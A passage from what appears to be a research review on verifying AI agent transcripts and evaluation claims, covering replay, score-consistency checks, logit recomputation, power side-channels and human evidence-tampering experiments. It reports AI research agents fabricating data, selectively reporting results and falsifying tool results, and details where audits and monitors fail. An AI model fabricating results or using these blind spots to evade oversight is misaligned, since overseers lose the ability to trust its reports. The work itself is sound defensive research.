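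Recording the game lowered its frame rate by 13 per cent, from 158 to 137 frames a second, and produced about 148 megabytes of compressed log an hour. An audit took nearly as long as the game, since replaying a log that covered 2,216 seconds took 1,977 seconds. An auditor can save time by checking only some stretches, each starting from a saved copy of the machine's state, but may miss a fault in a stretch that was skipped.

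For an AI agent, the harness and the agent's machine could take Bob's role, and the model's provider or a customer could take Alice's. If the operator had rigged the harness to report failed tests as passes, the agreed copy would send the model "3 failed" during the audit, and the mismatch would expose the change. A proxy that only copies the model's traffic would not detect the change.

The guarantee covers much less if the agent itself does the tampering. Haeberlen and colleagues had to stop players from installing software during the game, because a replay would install the cheat again and match the log. Coding agents routinely install and change software. If an agent uses permitted commands to alter its own machine, the replay will alter the copy in the same way and report no fault. The examiner could still watch the replay with analysis tools too slow for live use to see which programs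 really ran.

A replay also uses the local inputs in the log without checking where they came from. A Counterstrike player could have a second program move the mouse, and the log would show only skilful mouse movements. Likewise, an auditor couldn't tell from a replay whether an approval typed at the agent's keyboard came from the person named in it.

### Why agent runs rarely repeat

Complete recordings of a virtual machine are unusual, so most examiners have only a transcript and perhaps the code. If they run the agent again on the same task, it will probably act differently. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) gives three reasons: the model's replies vary, tools read information that changes, and small differences add up over many steps. Even if each of 50 steps had a 98 per cent chance of repeating, the whole run would repeat only about 36 per cent of the time.

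Programs that run at the same time are also hard to replay, because the order in which they finish can affect the result. The 2010 prototype avoided this problem by giving each virtual machine only one processor core. Replay with several cores is possible but has much higher overhead.

Many programs also use random numbers, and setting the same seed doesn't always reproduce them. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) used 147 archived runs (76 successes and 71 failures) from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. The archive included the code that the agent had executed, so the researchers could re-run it unchanged without calling the model. They tried both the declared settings and a version that reset the random number generator before every step, but didn't claim to know which the original software had used. An examiner who doesn't know the original setup can't treat a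 mismatch as evidence of tampering until they have ruled out a mistake in their own reconstruction.

*Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again, from a controlled replay, in which the experimenter fixes the tools' responses. In a live rerun, a difference from the original run may come from the agent or from the tools. A controlled replay rules out the tools as the cause, but the agent may make a request that has no stored response, so the experimenter needs a rule for handling such requests.

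To look for tampering, an examiner would probably do best to mix the two:

| Part of the run | What the examiner does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model's replies | Takes them from the record | A live model might choose different commands |
| Commands on the agent's machine | Runs them again | Their results are what the examiner wants to test |
| Web pages | Takes them from the record and looks for outside copies | The pages may have changed |
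| Clock readings and random numbers | Takes them from the record where possible | Programs may behave differently without them |

Chronicle supports this kind of mixture, although Chawla and Koul built it to test whether a change to an agent's code fixes an earlier failure. It records every exchange between the agent's program and anything unpredictable, and the user chooses which exchanges to replay from the record and which to run live. Recording added 23 microseconds per exchange, and a full replay gave identical results 20 times in a row. The test covered only six recorded failures and used a simulated model, so it provides little evidence about how Chronicle would perform on long runs with many tools.

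In the September 2026 evaluation, Seyedkazemi Ardebili's recording system, NovaFabric, replayed ten scenarios without calling a live model. However, only two of ten workloads that used tools ran to the end, because the system could not yet supply stored tool results. By October it could also supply results from tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. Seyedkazemi Ardebili does not claim exact replay for models that run on a provider's servers, because providers change them. The system's "exact" mode only reports whether a record contains enough settings to attempt an exact replay.

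Replaying an agent's commands can be much quicker than the original run if the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model. Some commands, such as those that train a large model, cost too much to repeat.

A single rerun can also mislead, because some tests pass on one run and fail on the next. Suppose the log records a pass, but the examiner reruns the test 20 times from the same state and it fails every time. A test that passes 14 per cent of the time would have only about a 5 per cent chance of failing 20 times in a row, so the true pass rate is probably below 14 per cent. The recorded pass could still be honest, but if the pass rate is that low and a forger would always have written "passed", a forger is at least seven times as likely as an honest run to produce that record.

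### Whether a score adds up

Evaluation software sends the model's answers to a scorer, which marks each one, and then averages the marks to produce the evaluation score. An examiner can repeat these steps without running the model again. Averaging the recorded marks again exposes a changed score. Running the scorer on the stored answers exposes changed marks, although a scorer that is itself a language model may not give the same mark twice. If somebody changed the answers as well, the examiner has to compare them with the transcripts to detect this.

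The final percentage and the number of test items are sometimes enough to show that a reported score is impossible. Suppose a developer reports 85.0 per cent on a benchmark of 150 items, with each item marked either right or wrong. No whole number of correct answers gives that score, because 127 correct is 84.7 per cent and 128 is 85.3 per cent. Nick Brown and James Heathers devised this check for averages in psychology papers and called it GRIM, for granularity-related inconsistency of means.

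GRIM detects fewer forged scores as the number of test items grows. A 150-item test can produce only 151 of the 1,001 percentages with one decimal place from 0.0 to 100.0, so a forger who picked one at random would fail the check about 85 per cent of the time. With 500 items, the failure rate falls to 50 per cent. With 1,000 or more, GRIM detects no forged scores unless the developer reports a second decimal place.

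A score that fails GRIM often has an innocent explanation. If three items crashed and the developer left them out, 125 correct answers out of 147 give the reported 85.0 per cent. So does the average of two full runs with 127 and 128 correct. Partial credit can also make a score fail. The examiner should ask how many items and runs went into the score before suspecting anyone. A careful forger will pass the test by choosing a number of correct answers first and calculating the percentage from it.

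### Whether the work fits the time

The token counts and durations in an evaluation log should match the work claimed. Suppose the 150 items averaged 40,000 tokens each, or 6 million in total. If the developer ran ten items at once and the model wrote 80 tokens a second on each, the evaluation should have taken about two hours and five minutes. If the log records only 20 minutes, the total rate would have been 5,000 tokens a second instead of 800. The developer may have run more items at once or reused stored answers, and the provider's bill should help establish which.

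Repeated runs should also differ by a believable amount. If the model solves item i with probability p_i, and the items are independent, the number of correct answers typically varies by

√( Σ p_i (1 − p_i) )

Suppose the model always solves 100 of the items, never solves 10, and solves each of the other 40 two-thirds of the time. Only those 40 make the score vary between runs, typically by about three items, or two percentage points. The chance that five runs would all have the same number correct is about one in 7,000.

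Identical scores across five runs would be suspicious unless the runs reused stored answers or the settings made the model nearly deterministic. If the runs reused stored answers, the answers match word for word and the later runs finish very quickly. The examiner also needs the item probabilities, and estimating them usually requires running the evaluation several more times.

### Fabricated data in AI-run research

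A score can pass all these checks even if the data behind it were invented. At a conference on research integrity, the computer scientist Nihar Shah presented a study of AI systems that carry out whole research projects. The systems' violations included making up data, according to the opening of a May 2026 *Science* story reprinted by Library Learning Space (2026).

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, which first appeared as a preprint in September 2025. Both systems design experiments, run them and write up the results. The researchers invented a puzzle in which a hidden rule accepts or rejects strings of coloured shapes, so that the models could not have seen the task in training.

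They then secretly reversed 20 or 30 per cent of the answers in the test data. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would disagree with every reversed answer, so its accuracy should be about 80 or 70 per cent. A much higher score would mean that the system had seen the test answers or had not used the data it was given. Each system did 20 runs, including these:

| System and run | Expected maximum | Reported accuracy | Data the system used |
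|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2, run 7 | 80% | 100% | Part of the data, or invented data |
| The AI Scientist v2, run 13 | 70% | 100% | Part of the data, or invented data |
| The AI Scientist v2, run 3 | 80% | 80.3% | Part of the data, or invented data |
| Agent Laboratory, run 16 | 70% | 71.0% | Part of the data |
| Agent Laboratory, run 11 | 70% | 66.0% | Invented data |

Checking scores against the maximum exposes the two perfect scores but not run 3, because chance alone could add 0.3 points on a test of 10,000 items. It also misses Agent Laboratory's invented data, which produced a score well below the maximum. Luo and colleagues found those cases by reading the code and logs. Neither of the Agent Laboratory papers disclosed the change of data, and The AI Scientist v2 disclosed it only sometimes.

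The researchers found no sign that either system had looked at the test answers. In the run with invented data, the reason recorded in Agent Laboratory's log was faster training or prototyping. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* reports that the agents fabricated results when experiments went badly, which suggests more of a motive than the preprint establishes. Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, told *Science* that the core findings were "worth taking seriously".

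Luo and colleagues also measured how much the logs help a reviewer. They looked at four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, training on test data, misusing metrics and reporting only the best results. For each fault, they collected 200 projects, half of which had it, and asked the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect it.

| What the reviewer saw | Faulty projects flagged | Sound projects flagged | Likelihood ratio |
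|---|---|---|---|
| The paper alone | 47% | 44% | 1.1 |
| The paper, logs and code | 78% | 30% | 2.6 |

With the paper alone, the reviewer was practically guessing. With the logs and code, it caught most of the faults but also flagged nearly a third of the sound projects. If one project in ten had a fault, fewer than one in four flagged projects would be faulty. The reviewer did best at detecting training on test data, with a ratio of about 3.8.

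These rates may not hold for tampered records. Some faults were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers added them by hand and edited the logs to match the altered code. The reviewer was never given a log that concealed what the code had done. Both research systems and the reviewing model also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

Other studies have found similar behaviour. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) cites analyses of logs in which research agents, after a program failed, generated placeholder data and reported results as though the analysis had worked. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites MLR-Bench, a benchmark whose makers found fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80 per cent of the cases they inspected. It also cites two case studies from 2026 in which agents reported real results selectively.

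How a system stores its logs affects how well a reviewer can use them. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) inserted errors into claims from its own research agent and two competing agents, then had other agents audit the claims. The auditors were less accurate with the competitors' traces, one of which was only a working folder of logs, code and figures. An independent test would be more convincing, because the developers were comparing their own product with others.

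### False or misleading results that pass

Re-running commands and recomputing scores can't detect a dishonest method that the log records accurately. Luo and colleagues showed this with an experiment on how Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 choose which result to report. They gave each system five finished projects, then swapped the test scores so that the project with the worst training results had the best test score. After the swap, The AI Scientist v2 chose that project 49 per cent of the time, up from zero, and Agent Laboratory chose it 10 per cent of the time, up from 1 per cent.

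If a developer runs a benchmark several times and reports only the best score, that score still comes from a real run, and the item results add up to it. If repeated runs of a 150-item benchmark typically vary by two percentage points, the best of 20 will score almost four points above the average. An examiner can discover the selection only if the log includes the other 19 runs.

Rerunning an evaluation with the same test material repeats any mistake in that material. Seyedkazemi Ardebili withdrew a measurement of how well NovaFabric removes passwords and other secrets after finding a defect in the evaluation's test material. Anyone who had rerun the evaluation with that material would probably have reproduced the wrong figure.

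A false entry can also agree with the final state of the machine. In Dai and colleagues' experiment with a harness that reported failed tests as passes, the agent usually fixed the fault anyway. Rerunning the tests on the finished code would then have produced real passes and not revealed the earlier false ones. To check an earlier result, the examiner needs the files as they were when the command ran. A recorder can provide them by saving a copy after every step.

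Re-running a command from the right state can't expose an invented result that happens to be correct. Suppose an agent's log records a test run that never took place, on code that would have passed. An examiner who runs the tests will get the same result as the log. Only evidence about the run itself, such as its duration or an independent list of the programs that started, could show that it never happened.

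## Traces left by the model's own computation

An examiner can check a model's recorded words by re-running the model, much as they can check a command's recorded output by re-running the command. A language model writes one token at a time and computes each one from all the text before it. Anyone with the same model, the same preceding text and the same random numbers can repeat the calculation and check whether it produces the recorded token.

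### How a model picks a token

At each step the model calculates a score, called a logit, for every token it could write next. The software around it then makes the choice, usually with some randomness. One common method adds a random amount to each logit and picks the token with the highest total:

z_i = ℓ_i + T g_i

Here ℓ_i is the logit of token i, g_i is the random amount, and T is the temperature, which sets how much chance affects the choice of token. At a temperature of zero, the sampler always selects the token with the highest logit. The random amounts come from a seed, so anyone with the seed can regenerate them.

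In the invented log where three tests failed, the choice of the agent's next word might look like this, with T = 1 and only three candidates:

| Next word | Logit | Random amount | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 4.0 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| Opening | 3.5 | 1.1 | 4.6 |
| Done | −1.0 | 0.6 | −0.4 |

The software picks "Opening", as in "Opening the failing file". A verifier who repeats the calculation gets the same totals and the same word. If the record had "Done" instead, the verifier would find that its total was 5.0 lower than the total for "Opening", and would have good reason to doubt that the model wrote "Done".

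Checking a text is faster than generating it because the model has to write tokens in sequence, while the verifier can process the finished text all at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the speedup at three to five times as many tokens per second. The verifier also feeds in the recorded tokens rather than its own choices, so one disagreement doesn't cause later ones.

### Why honest runs disagree

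Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum summary of work by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because rounding loses the 0.1, but subtracting 10^20 from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

A model's logits come from many additions, and their order can depend on how many requests the server processes together. This batch size changes with other customers' traffic. Willison (2025) quotes the company's September 2025 post, which identifies this variation as the main reason the same prompt gets different answers. Karvonen and colleagues report that in the company's test, 1,000 runs of one prompt at a temperature of zero produced 80 different answers. The chip type and software version can also change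 the order of the additions.

These rounding errors are usually too small to change the chosen token unless two tokens are almost tied. *MarginGate* (2026) found that changes in batch size rarely altered a token, and that many of the alterations occurred at near-ties. In the example, "Opening" leads by 0.4, a margin that rounding would seldom overturn.

Providers can remove this noise when they run the model. Some software keeps the order of additions the same for every batch size, so a verifier with the same hardware can require an exact match. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that replays short stretches of recent tokens and rolls back if they differ. MarginGate rechecks only the near-ties, about 19 per cent of steps for one small model. But most existing transcripts come from ordinary servers, so verifiers must allow for small numerical differences when checking them.

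### Setting a tolerance

Suppose, for illustration, that the verifier disagrees with 2 per cent of honest tokens and 40 per cent of substituted ones. In 100 tokens, an honest passage then has about 2 disagreements and a substituted one about 40. If the verifier rejects any passage with 10 or more, it rejects about 1 in 30,000 honest passages and almost never accepts a substituted one. This assumes that the disagreements are independent, which they may not be if a difficult sentence produces several near-ties.

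The same tolerance fails for a small substitution. If a forger replaced only 5 of the 100 tokens, the verifier should expect about 3.9 disagreements, but about one honest passage in seven has at least four.

In tests by Karvonen and colleagues on three open-weight models, between 95 and more than 99 per cent of honest tokens matched, depending on the model and on how much the provider's hardware and software differed from the verifier's. When the provider had used a different seed, 76 to 85 per cent still matched, because at most steps one token is so much more probable than the others that the random numbers make no difference. The 40 per cent disagreement rate in the invented example is therefore too high for a forger who uses the same model, whose text might disagree only 15 to 24 per cent of the time.

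### Tests built for dishonest providers

Researchers developed these checks for customers who pay for one model and may receive a cheaper one. For example, a provider can save money by rounding the model's weights to four bits each, which makes the answers slightly worse.

Token-DiFR, the seeded test by Karvonen and colleagues, measures how far each recorded token falls behind the verifier's choice:

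δ = max_i z_i − z_recorded

The test caps very large gaps and averages the rest over many tokens. It detected four-bit rounding with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, in which the provider stores the model's working memory less precisely. For one model, it could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 even with 10,000 tokens, because the researchers had pooled honest runs from different hardware and the noise in those runs hid the change.

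A verifier without the seed can instead check whether the recorded tokens have about the right average probability. Karvonen and colleagues showed that a provider can defeat this check by adjusting the temperature of a degraded model until the average looks normal. Detection then fell almost to chance, but the seeded test still worked.

Other methods compare activations, the intermediate numbers a model calculates before its logits. They give evidence even when the tokens match, but the provider has to save a compact fingerprint of the activations during the run. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) saves the 128 largest values once every 32 tokens, since rounding affects large values least. It encodes the values as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes. The verifier recomputes the activations and compares them with the saved ones. A floating-point number consists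 of an exponent, which sets its size, and a string of digits. TOPLOC rejects a passage if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the digits differ too much where the exponents agree.

Honest runs on different chips and software had at most 28 mismatched exponents, while runs of a different model had at least 125. Other tests added hidden instructions to the prompt and verified the answers without them. An instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement caused at least 95 mismatches, one to avoid the subjects of homelessness and poverty at least 74, and a very short one to praise tacos at least 67. TOPLOC made no errors in these tests. However, its limits were chosen after the honest runs' errors had been analysed, which partly explains the absence of false alarms. The gap between 28 and 67 is better evidence that the method can distinguish honest runs from altered ones.

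| Method | What the provider has to save | What the verifier compares | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | The tokens and the seed | The recorded token's total and the highest total | Four-bit rounding, AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens |
| Activation-DiFR | A few random combinations of the activations | The distance between saved and recomputed values | Four-bit rounding, AUC above 0.999 with 2 tokens |
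| TOPLOC | 258 bytes for every 32 tokens | The exponents and digits of the largest activations | All tested changes of model and prompt, with no false alarms |

Saving the TOPLOC fingerprint took about a quarter of a millisecond per token for a medium-sized model, and checking took 81 milliseconds. A full cryptographic proof gives much stronger guarantees but is far slower. Ong and colleagues calculate that one such system would need about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token reply and 18 days to check it. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes TOPLOC in live use, in a project that trained a model partly on computers it didn't control. The project checked batches up to 100 times faster than contributors had generated them, and it could check a random sample because contributors didn't know which batches would be chosen.

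An activation fingerprint doesn't show that the model chose the text. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider can write any reply, run the correct model over it and save valid fingerprints. This hardly matters to a customer worried about being given a cheaper model, because the provider still has to run the expensive one. But it is a serious problem for detecting forged transcripts, and only the seeded test addresses it.

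Most later methods have the same purpose. *IMMACULATE* (2026) measures how far a run departs from an ideal calculation without rounding noise, in order to detect a substituted model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a test that detects a provider submitting the real activations of a substitute model. It separately tries attacks in which the provider constructs false activations to fit the expected model. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) uses cryptographic proofs for only a sample of the calculation, which reduces the work of proving, but false values in the unchecked parts could go undetected.

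### When somebody edits a tool result

Suppose the three tests failed and somebody changed the result to "all passed" after the run. The agent's next word is still "Opening", because the model computed it from the original result. A verifier who has only the edited transcript gets different logits. With the same seed, the invented totals become:

| Next word | Total after "3 failed" | Total after "all passed" |
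|---|---|---|
| Three | 4.2 | −1.8 |
| Opening | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| Done | −0.4 | 4.6 |

The verifier now predicts "Done", and the recorded word scores 4.0 lower, a gap far larger than rounding would normally explain. A careful reader might notice that the agent is trying to fix tests that passed. Recomputation measures the same contradiction and could in principle detect one too subtle for a reader to notice.

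Nobody appears to have tested this on agent transcripts, so its success rate is unknown. The closest published evidence is probably the TOPLOC test with hidden instructions, but those instructions were meant to shape the model's answers. Most tool results influence the answers less, and Ong and colleagues warn that minor prompt changes are significantly harder to detect.

Without the seed, an examiner could compare probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the probability of a token is

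p_i = e^(ℓ_i) / Σ_j e^(ℓ_j)

In the example, the recorded word, "Opening", has a probability of about 38 per cent after "3 failed" and 1.1 per cent after "all passed". It is therefore about 34 times as probable if the model saw the failures, and this figure is the likelihood ratio between the two versions of the tool result. The examiner has to choose the alternative version before looking at what the agent did next.

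Most of the evidence would probably lie just after the edit. Once the agent has written "Opening the failing file", those words make further talk of failures likely whatever the tool result says. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026), which is about detecting AI-written text, measures a related effect. It compares a token's probability given all the earlier text with its probability given only the last k tokens:

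Δ = log p(token | all earlier text) − log p(token | last k tokens)

Where Δ is close to zero, the more distant text hardly affected that token, so an edit to that text would probably leave little trace in the token.

An average over the whole reply could hide a few large gaps near the edit. Karvonen and colleagues found a similar problem when they simulated a fault that affected 1 per cent of tokens. For one model, when the fault was a random choice between the two leading tokens, it could not be detected from the average gap. Counting only the very largest gaps detected it perfectly, given 10,000 tokens. An examiner of an edited transcript would have far fewer tokens, but could start with those right after a suspicious result.

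Some edits would leave no usable evidence, including any edit to a run's last tool result. If somebody changes "212 passed" to "214 passed", the agent's next action may be consistent with either number, and only a sentence that repeats the original number would be likely to conflict with the edit.

Recomputation also can't detect a tool result that was already false when the model read it, as with the July agents' falsified tool calls. It can't be used on the tool result itself, because the model didn't generate that text.

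A forger can also change the result and let the same model continue from there, replacing the rest of the transcript. The model then actually generates all the new tokens from the edited text. Reusing the original seed doesn't change this, because the seed fixes only the random numbers. But the continuation may include different commands, and the forger needs believable results for those too.

The seeded test should do better against fabricated model output, such as the false claim in Dai and colleagues' experiment about rerunning the tests. Suppose a forger adds a 30-token claim written by the same model with a different seed. At the rates Karvonen and colleagues measured, about five to seven of those tokens should differ from the verifier's, compared with fewer than one in an honest passage of the same length on closely matched systems.

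A simpler approach is to ask a model whether a message looks out of place. In an example from *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a message about a software tool appears in a conversation about the Holocaust. Claude Sonnet 4 estimated the probability of tampering at 100 per cent, and GPT-4o estimated it at 95 per cent. A changed test result is much harder to spot. AI readers also did poorly on Dai and colleagues' more careful forgeries.

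### What the examiner needs

A transcript often doesn't match the text the model received. The harness may have omitted its standing instructions or the list of tools from the transcript, or shortened a long result before sending it to the model. Recomputing from the transcript then gives different logits even if nobody has tampered with the transcript.

Karvonen and colleagues audited five public services that offered the same Llama model. Three gave answers that differed noticeably from the reference. Two of these were using an older conversation format with an older system prompt, which probably explained much of the difference. An examiner can look at where the disagreements begin to help tell a missing system prompt from an edit, because a missing prompt should affect the whole transcript, while an edit affects only the tokens after it.

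The examiner also needs the model's weights, so only the provider can run these tests on a closed model such as Claude or GPT. But a provider that kept copies of the requests can compare them with the transcript instead. Recomputation is therefore most useful when an operator ran an open-weight model on its own computers and no outside copy exists.

### Timing

An examiner can compare token counts with durations for a single reply as well as for a whole evaluation. If a reply apparently arrived five times as fast as the model normally writes, the provider may have used speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. Karvonen and colleagues note that this often makes a model two to three times as fast. That would explain only part of the difference. To make this comparison, the examiner needs measured speeds for the service and timestamps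 that the harness didn't write.

### Power as a parallel to mains hum

The current a chip draws varies with its work, and a probe around the power cable can record these variations without relying on any software the operator controls. Of the traces a model leaves, this is the most like mains hum, which gets into audio recordings by itself, except that somebody has to record the chip's current separately and in advance.

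A recording of a chip's power use could contradict a log that shows a model writing for an hour while the chip was idle. It couldn't show whether a test result was "3 failed" or "all passed", and on a busy server it would combine the power used by many customers' work. Researchers have published experiments on the broader question of whether an operator who claims only to be running models is secretly training one. Governments might need to know this to enforce an agreement that limits training.

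Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the current of one Nvidia H200, an AI chip, while it ran 17 language models and 25 other workloads. From a five-second recording, their program distinguished training, ordinary use and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Training stood out mainly because the chip draws less power while it updates the model's weights. The hardest disguise to detect mixed small updates with ordinary use. The program identified 48 to 88 per cent of these cases, and at least 98 per cent after the researchers added a rule to detect the brief dip in power.

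The chip's own sensors are easier to use but less trustworthy, because the operator's software could invent the readings or replay old ones. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), by Rahman and Tajdari, tested such readings against 59 disguised training workloads, and detection fell to about 43 per cent for the hardest disguise.

These programs learned from examples of training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests recording approved work while inspectors have access to the operator's machines, then looking for later activity that differs from it. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on a single chip with a small model. The monitor learned only from recordings of ordinary use and idling. It then detected all 188 episodes of training hidden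 among ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The chip was idle for all but about half an hour of that time, so the false-alarm rate in ordinary use could be as high as six an hour.

The method depends on a trustworthy reference, as mains-hum analysis does. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level, the monitor missed all of the best-hidden training and raised no extra alarms to warn the inspectors. It still caught undisguised training, so it would have appeared to work in a simple test. The reference also needs recordings from several days, because a monitor using a few minutes from one session flagged 29 per cent of the same work on other days.

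### How much computing a power reading can rule out

Power gives only a rough idea of how much work a chip did, because the energy for each operation varies with the number format and the data. Suppose an operator declares 100 units of work, and the verifier knows only that each unit takes between 1.0 and 1.5 joules, so it has to accept any total up to 150 joules. If the operator does the declared work for 100 joules and can run hidden work at half a joule per unit, the remaining 50 joules are enough for another 100 units.

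Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, give the general limit as

C_hidden ≤ [ (r_high − r_low) C_declared + ΔE₀ ] / r_hidden

where C is an amount of work, r is the energy per operation, and ΔE₀ is the uncertainty about cooling, idling and other overheads. The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. With measurements from Nvidia A100 chips, they found that in the worst case a power reading could not exclude hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format. That is a cautious upper limit, but a schedule designed to draw the same energy as honest work could hide at least 0.41 times the capacity.

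Further restrictions, including re-running the declared work to measure its energy use, lowered the limit to 0.059. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and colleagues, proposes a similar combination, in which trusted chips would re-run some of the declared work and inspectors would check that the declared total matched the power readings. Neither method works alone, because re-running a declared task can't reveal an undeclared one, and the power limit is valid only if the declared work took place.

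For a whole data centre, inspectors might have only a slow meter on the main supply. Large training runs alternate between calculation and communication about once a second, which makes the power rise and fall. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that tracks this rhythm as it drifts, tested only on simulated power readings. With two readings a second, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. An operator could hide training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations by varying the work in each cycle, but over a full day the program still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small trials, this disguise either nearly doubled or more than tripled the computing needed for training. Other work with a similar rhythm also set off the alarm.

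## How hard it is to forge a consistent record

Every consistency check relies on the forger overlooking something. Real cases can't show how often that happens, because nobody notices a good forgery, as Janine Schneider points out in a talk transcribed in Forensic Focus' *Prudent Design Principles for Digital Tampering Experiments*. Schneider and others at the University of Erlangen-Nürnberg have therefore run experiments in which some people forge computer evidence and others try to detect the forgeries. The second group usually succeeded. But the forgers were people with only a few hours to work, and an AI system may not make the same mistakes.

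### Planting false evidence

Freiling and Hösch (2018), in *Controlled experiments in digital evidence tampering*, gave thirteen forensics students a copy of a computer's disk and asked them to make it look as if somebody had visited a certain website and downloaded pictures from it. The students could change any part of the disk with any tool, and they spent almost nine hours each on average. They then switched roles, and each analysed a disk that was equally likely to be a forgery or a genuine disk from a computer that had visited the site.

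The analysts recognised all six forgeries they received, mostly from the log files. Some forgers had left their editing scripts on the disk. Detecting a forgery took more than eleven hours on average, but always less time than making it, so these six must have been among the more careful ones. In the talk behind Forensic Focus' *How Trustworthy Is Digital Evidence?*, Hösch describes one forger who deleted log files. The deletion made the tampering fairly obvious but hard to prove, and that disk took the longest to analyse.

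The analysts made only one error, which was to call a genuine disk a forgery. The student had found log entries showing that the computer's time synchronisation was off. The researchers never found the cause, but it was not tampering. Hösch commented that "if you search long enough, you will find something that's hard to explain".

In another round, the students had to write a program to do the forging, and the researchers ran it. Analysts classified all six disks correctly, including two forgeries. An agent that can add lines to its log but can't read the result would have a similar handicap.

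*Tampering with digital evidence is hard* (Schneider, Wolf and Freiling, 2020) repeated the experiment with the contents of a laptop's working memory. The forgers, 23 students, took an average of about fifteen and a half hours to plant traces of a connection to a server that sold drugs. Analysts caught eight of ten forgeries and accepted all twelve genuine copies.

The two forgeries that passed took longer to make than the others, but they may have passed partly because of who analyzed them. One analyst was the only student who hadn't taken the introductory forensics course, and the other spent an hour on a task that took most people several hours.

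Six of the forgers rebuilt the memory record by setting up a similar computer, recording its memory and correcting whatever didn't fit the story. The other 17 edited the memory they had been given. Analysts found the rebuilt versions very consistent, especially in their network and user activity. When they caught one, it was often because a time the forger had changed conflicted with one the forger had missed. One forgery of each kind passed as genuine, too few to show which approach works better.

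### Removing true evidence

In *Prudent design principles for digital tampering experiments*, Schneider, Düsel and colleagues (2022) report three further experiments, in which the forgers had to remove the traces of a website visit. They also compare the results with the earlier ones:

| Forger's task | Analysts | Forgeries caught | Genuine copies wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a website visit to a disk | Students | 6 of 6 | 1 of 5 |
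| Add a connection to a memory copy | Students | 8 of 10 | 0 of 12 |
| Add a connection to a memory copy | Professional teams | 75 of 91 | 8 of 92 |
| Remove a website visit from a disk | Students | 20 of 31 | 0 of 12 |
| The same, with clearer instructions | Students | 19 of 21 | 3 of 21 |
| Remove a website visit from a disk | Professional teams | 34 of 54 | 17 of 47 |

For the professional teams, a flag had a likelihood ratio of about 9.5 when the forger had added evidence and about 1.7 when the forger had removed it. However, the students in the fifth row caught nearly all the removals. The professionals were competing for points at conferences, and some of them guessed. In the first removal experiment, the students misunderstood the task so often that the researchers changed the background story halfway through. The results therefore suggest only that removals can be harder to detect.

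The researchers asked the two best professional teams from the last experiment whether a perfect forgery is possible. One team thought it was, given enough effort, and the other did not.

Schneider and colleagues suspect that forgeries fail mainly because of metadata, such as timestamps and the references that connect one file to another. Correcting one of these details often makes another wrong, so the forger has to keep making corrections. If Schneider and colleagues are right, an agent's transcript should be easier to forge than a disk, because it may be a single text file with few such connections. This fits the study by Dai and colleagues, in which human readers missed most of the altered agent records.

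### Traces of the tampering itself

The forgers in these experiments worked on a copy. Someone who tampers with a running computer faces a further problem because the computer keeps recording what they do. *Strategies and Challenges of Timestamp Tampering for Improved Digital Forensic Event Reconstruction* (Vanini, Gruber and colleagues, 2025) examines how ten students dealt with this.

The students worked on a Windows computer whose user had received an email explaining that certain images were illegal and had then downloaded some. They had to make the download appear to have come before the email. They had administrator rights, two weeks and any software they wanted. The researchers studied what made the task difficult, and didn't measure how many of the forgeries an analyst would have caught.

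Every student left one event alone and moved the other. Three chose not to change the email because the mail server might still have a copy with the true time. One of these three had first planned to change the email, since that involved fewer files, and then thought of the server.

The students' tools and edits left new traces, which the paper calls second-order traces. Two students mostly ignored them, and one of these wrote that removing them would be "practically impossible and would continue indefinitely". Three tried to leave as few as possible. Others removed the traces, then the traces of removing them, and so on. The student who went furthest called this a "chain of issues", because each fix caused several new problems.

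Nine of the ten students checked their work, three of them with forensic timeline software or tools that look for altered timestamps. But running a check on the same computer also left traces. One student accidentally gave every timestamp the same value, and another accidentally overwrote all the free space on the disk. Vanini, Gruber and colleagues describe the students as working within a "tampering budget". They started with the files most directly connected to the event, and only a few reached the traces deeper in the system.

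An agent that falsifies its record during a run is in much the same position. The July agents had to use ordinary tool calls to prepare their false ones, and the transcripts recorded those ordinary calls. An operator has an easier task because they can edit a stored transcript on a private computer that no examiner will see.

### Language models that imitate a computer

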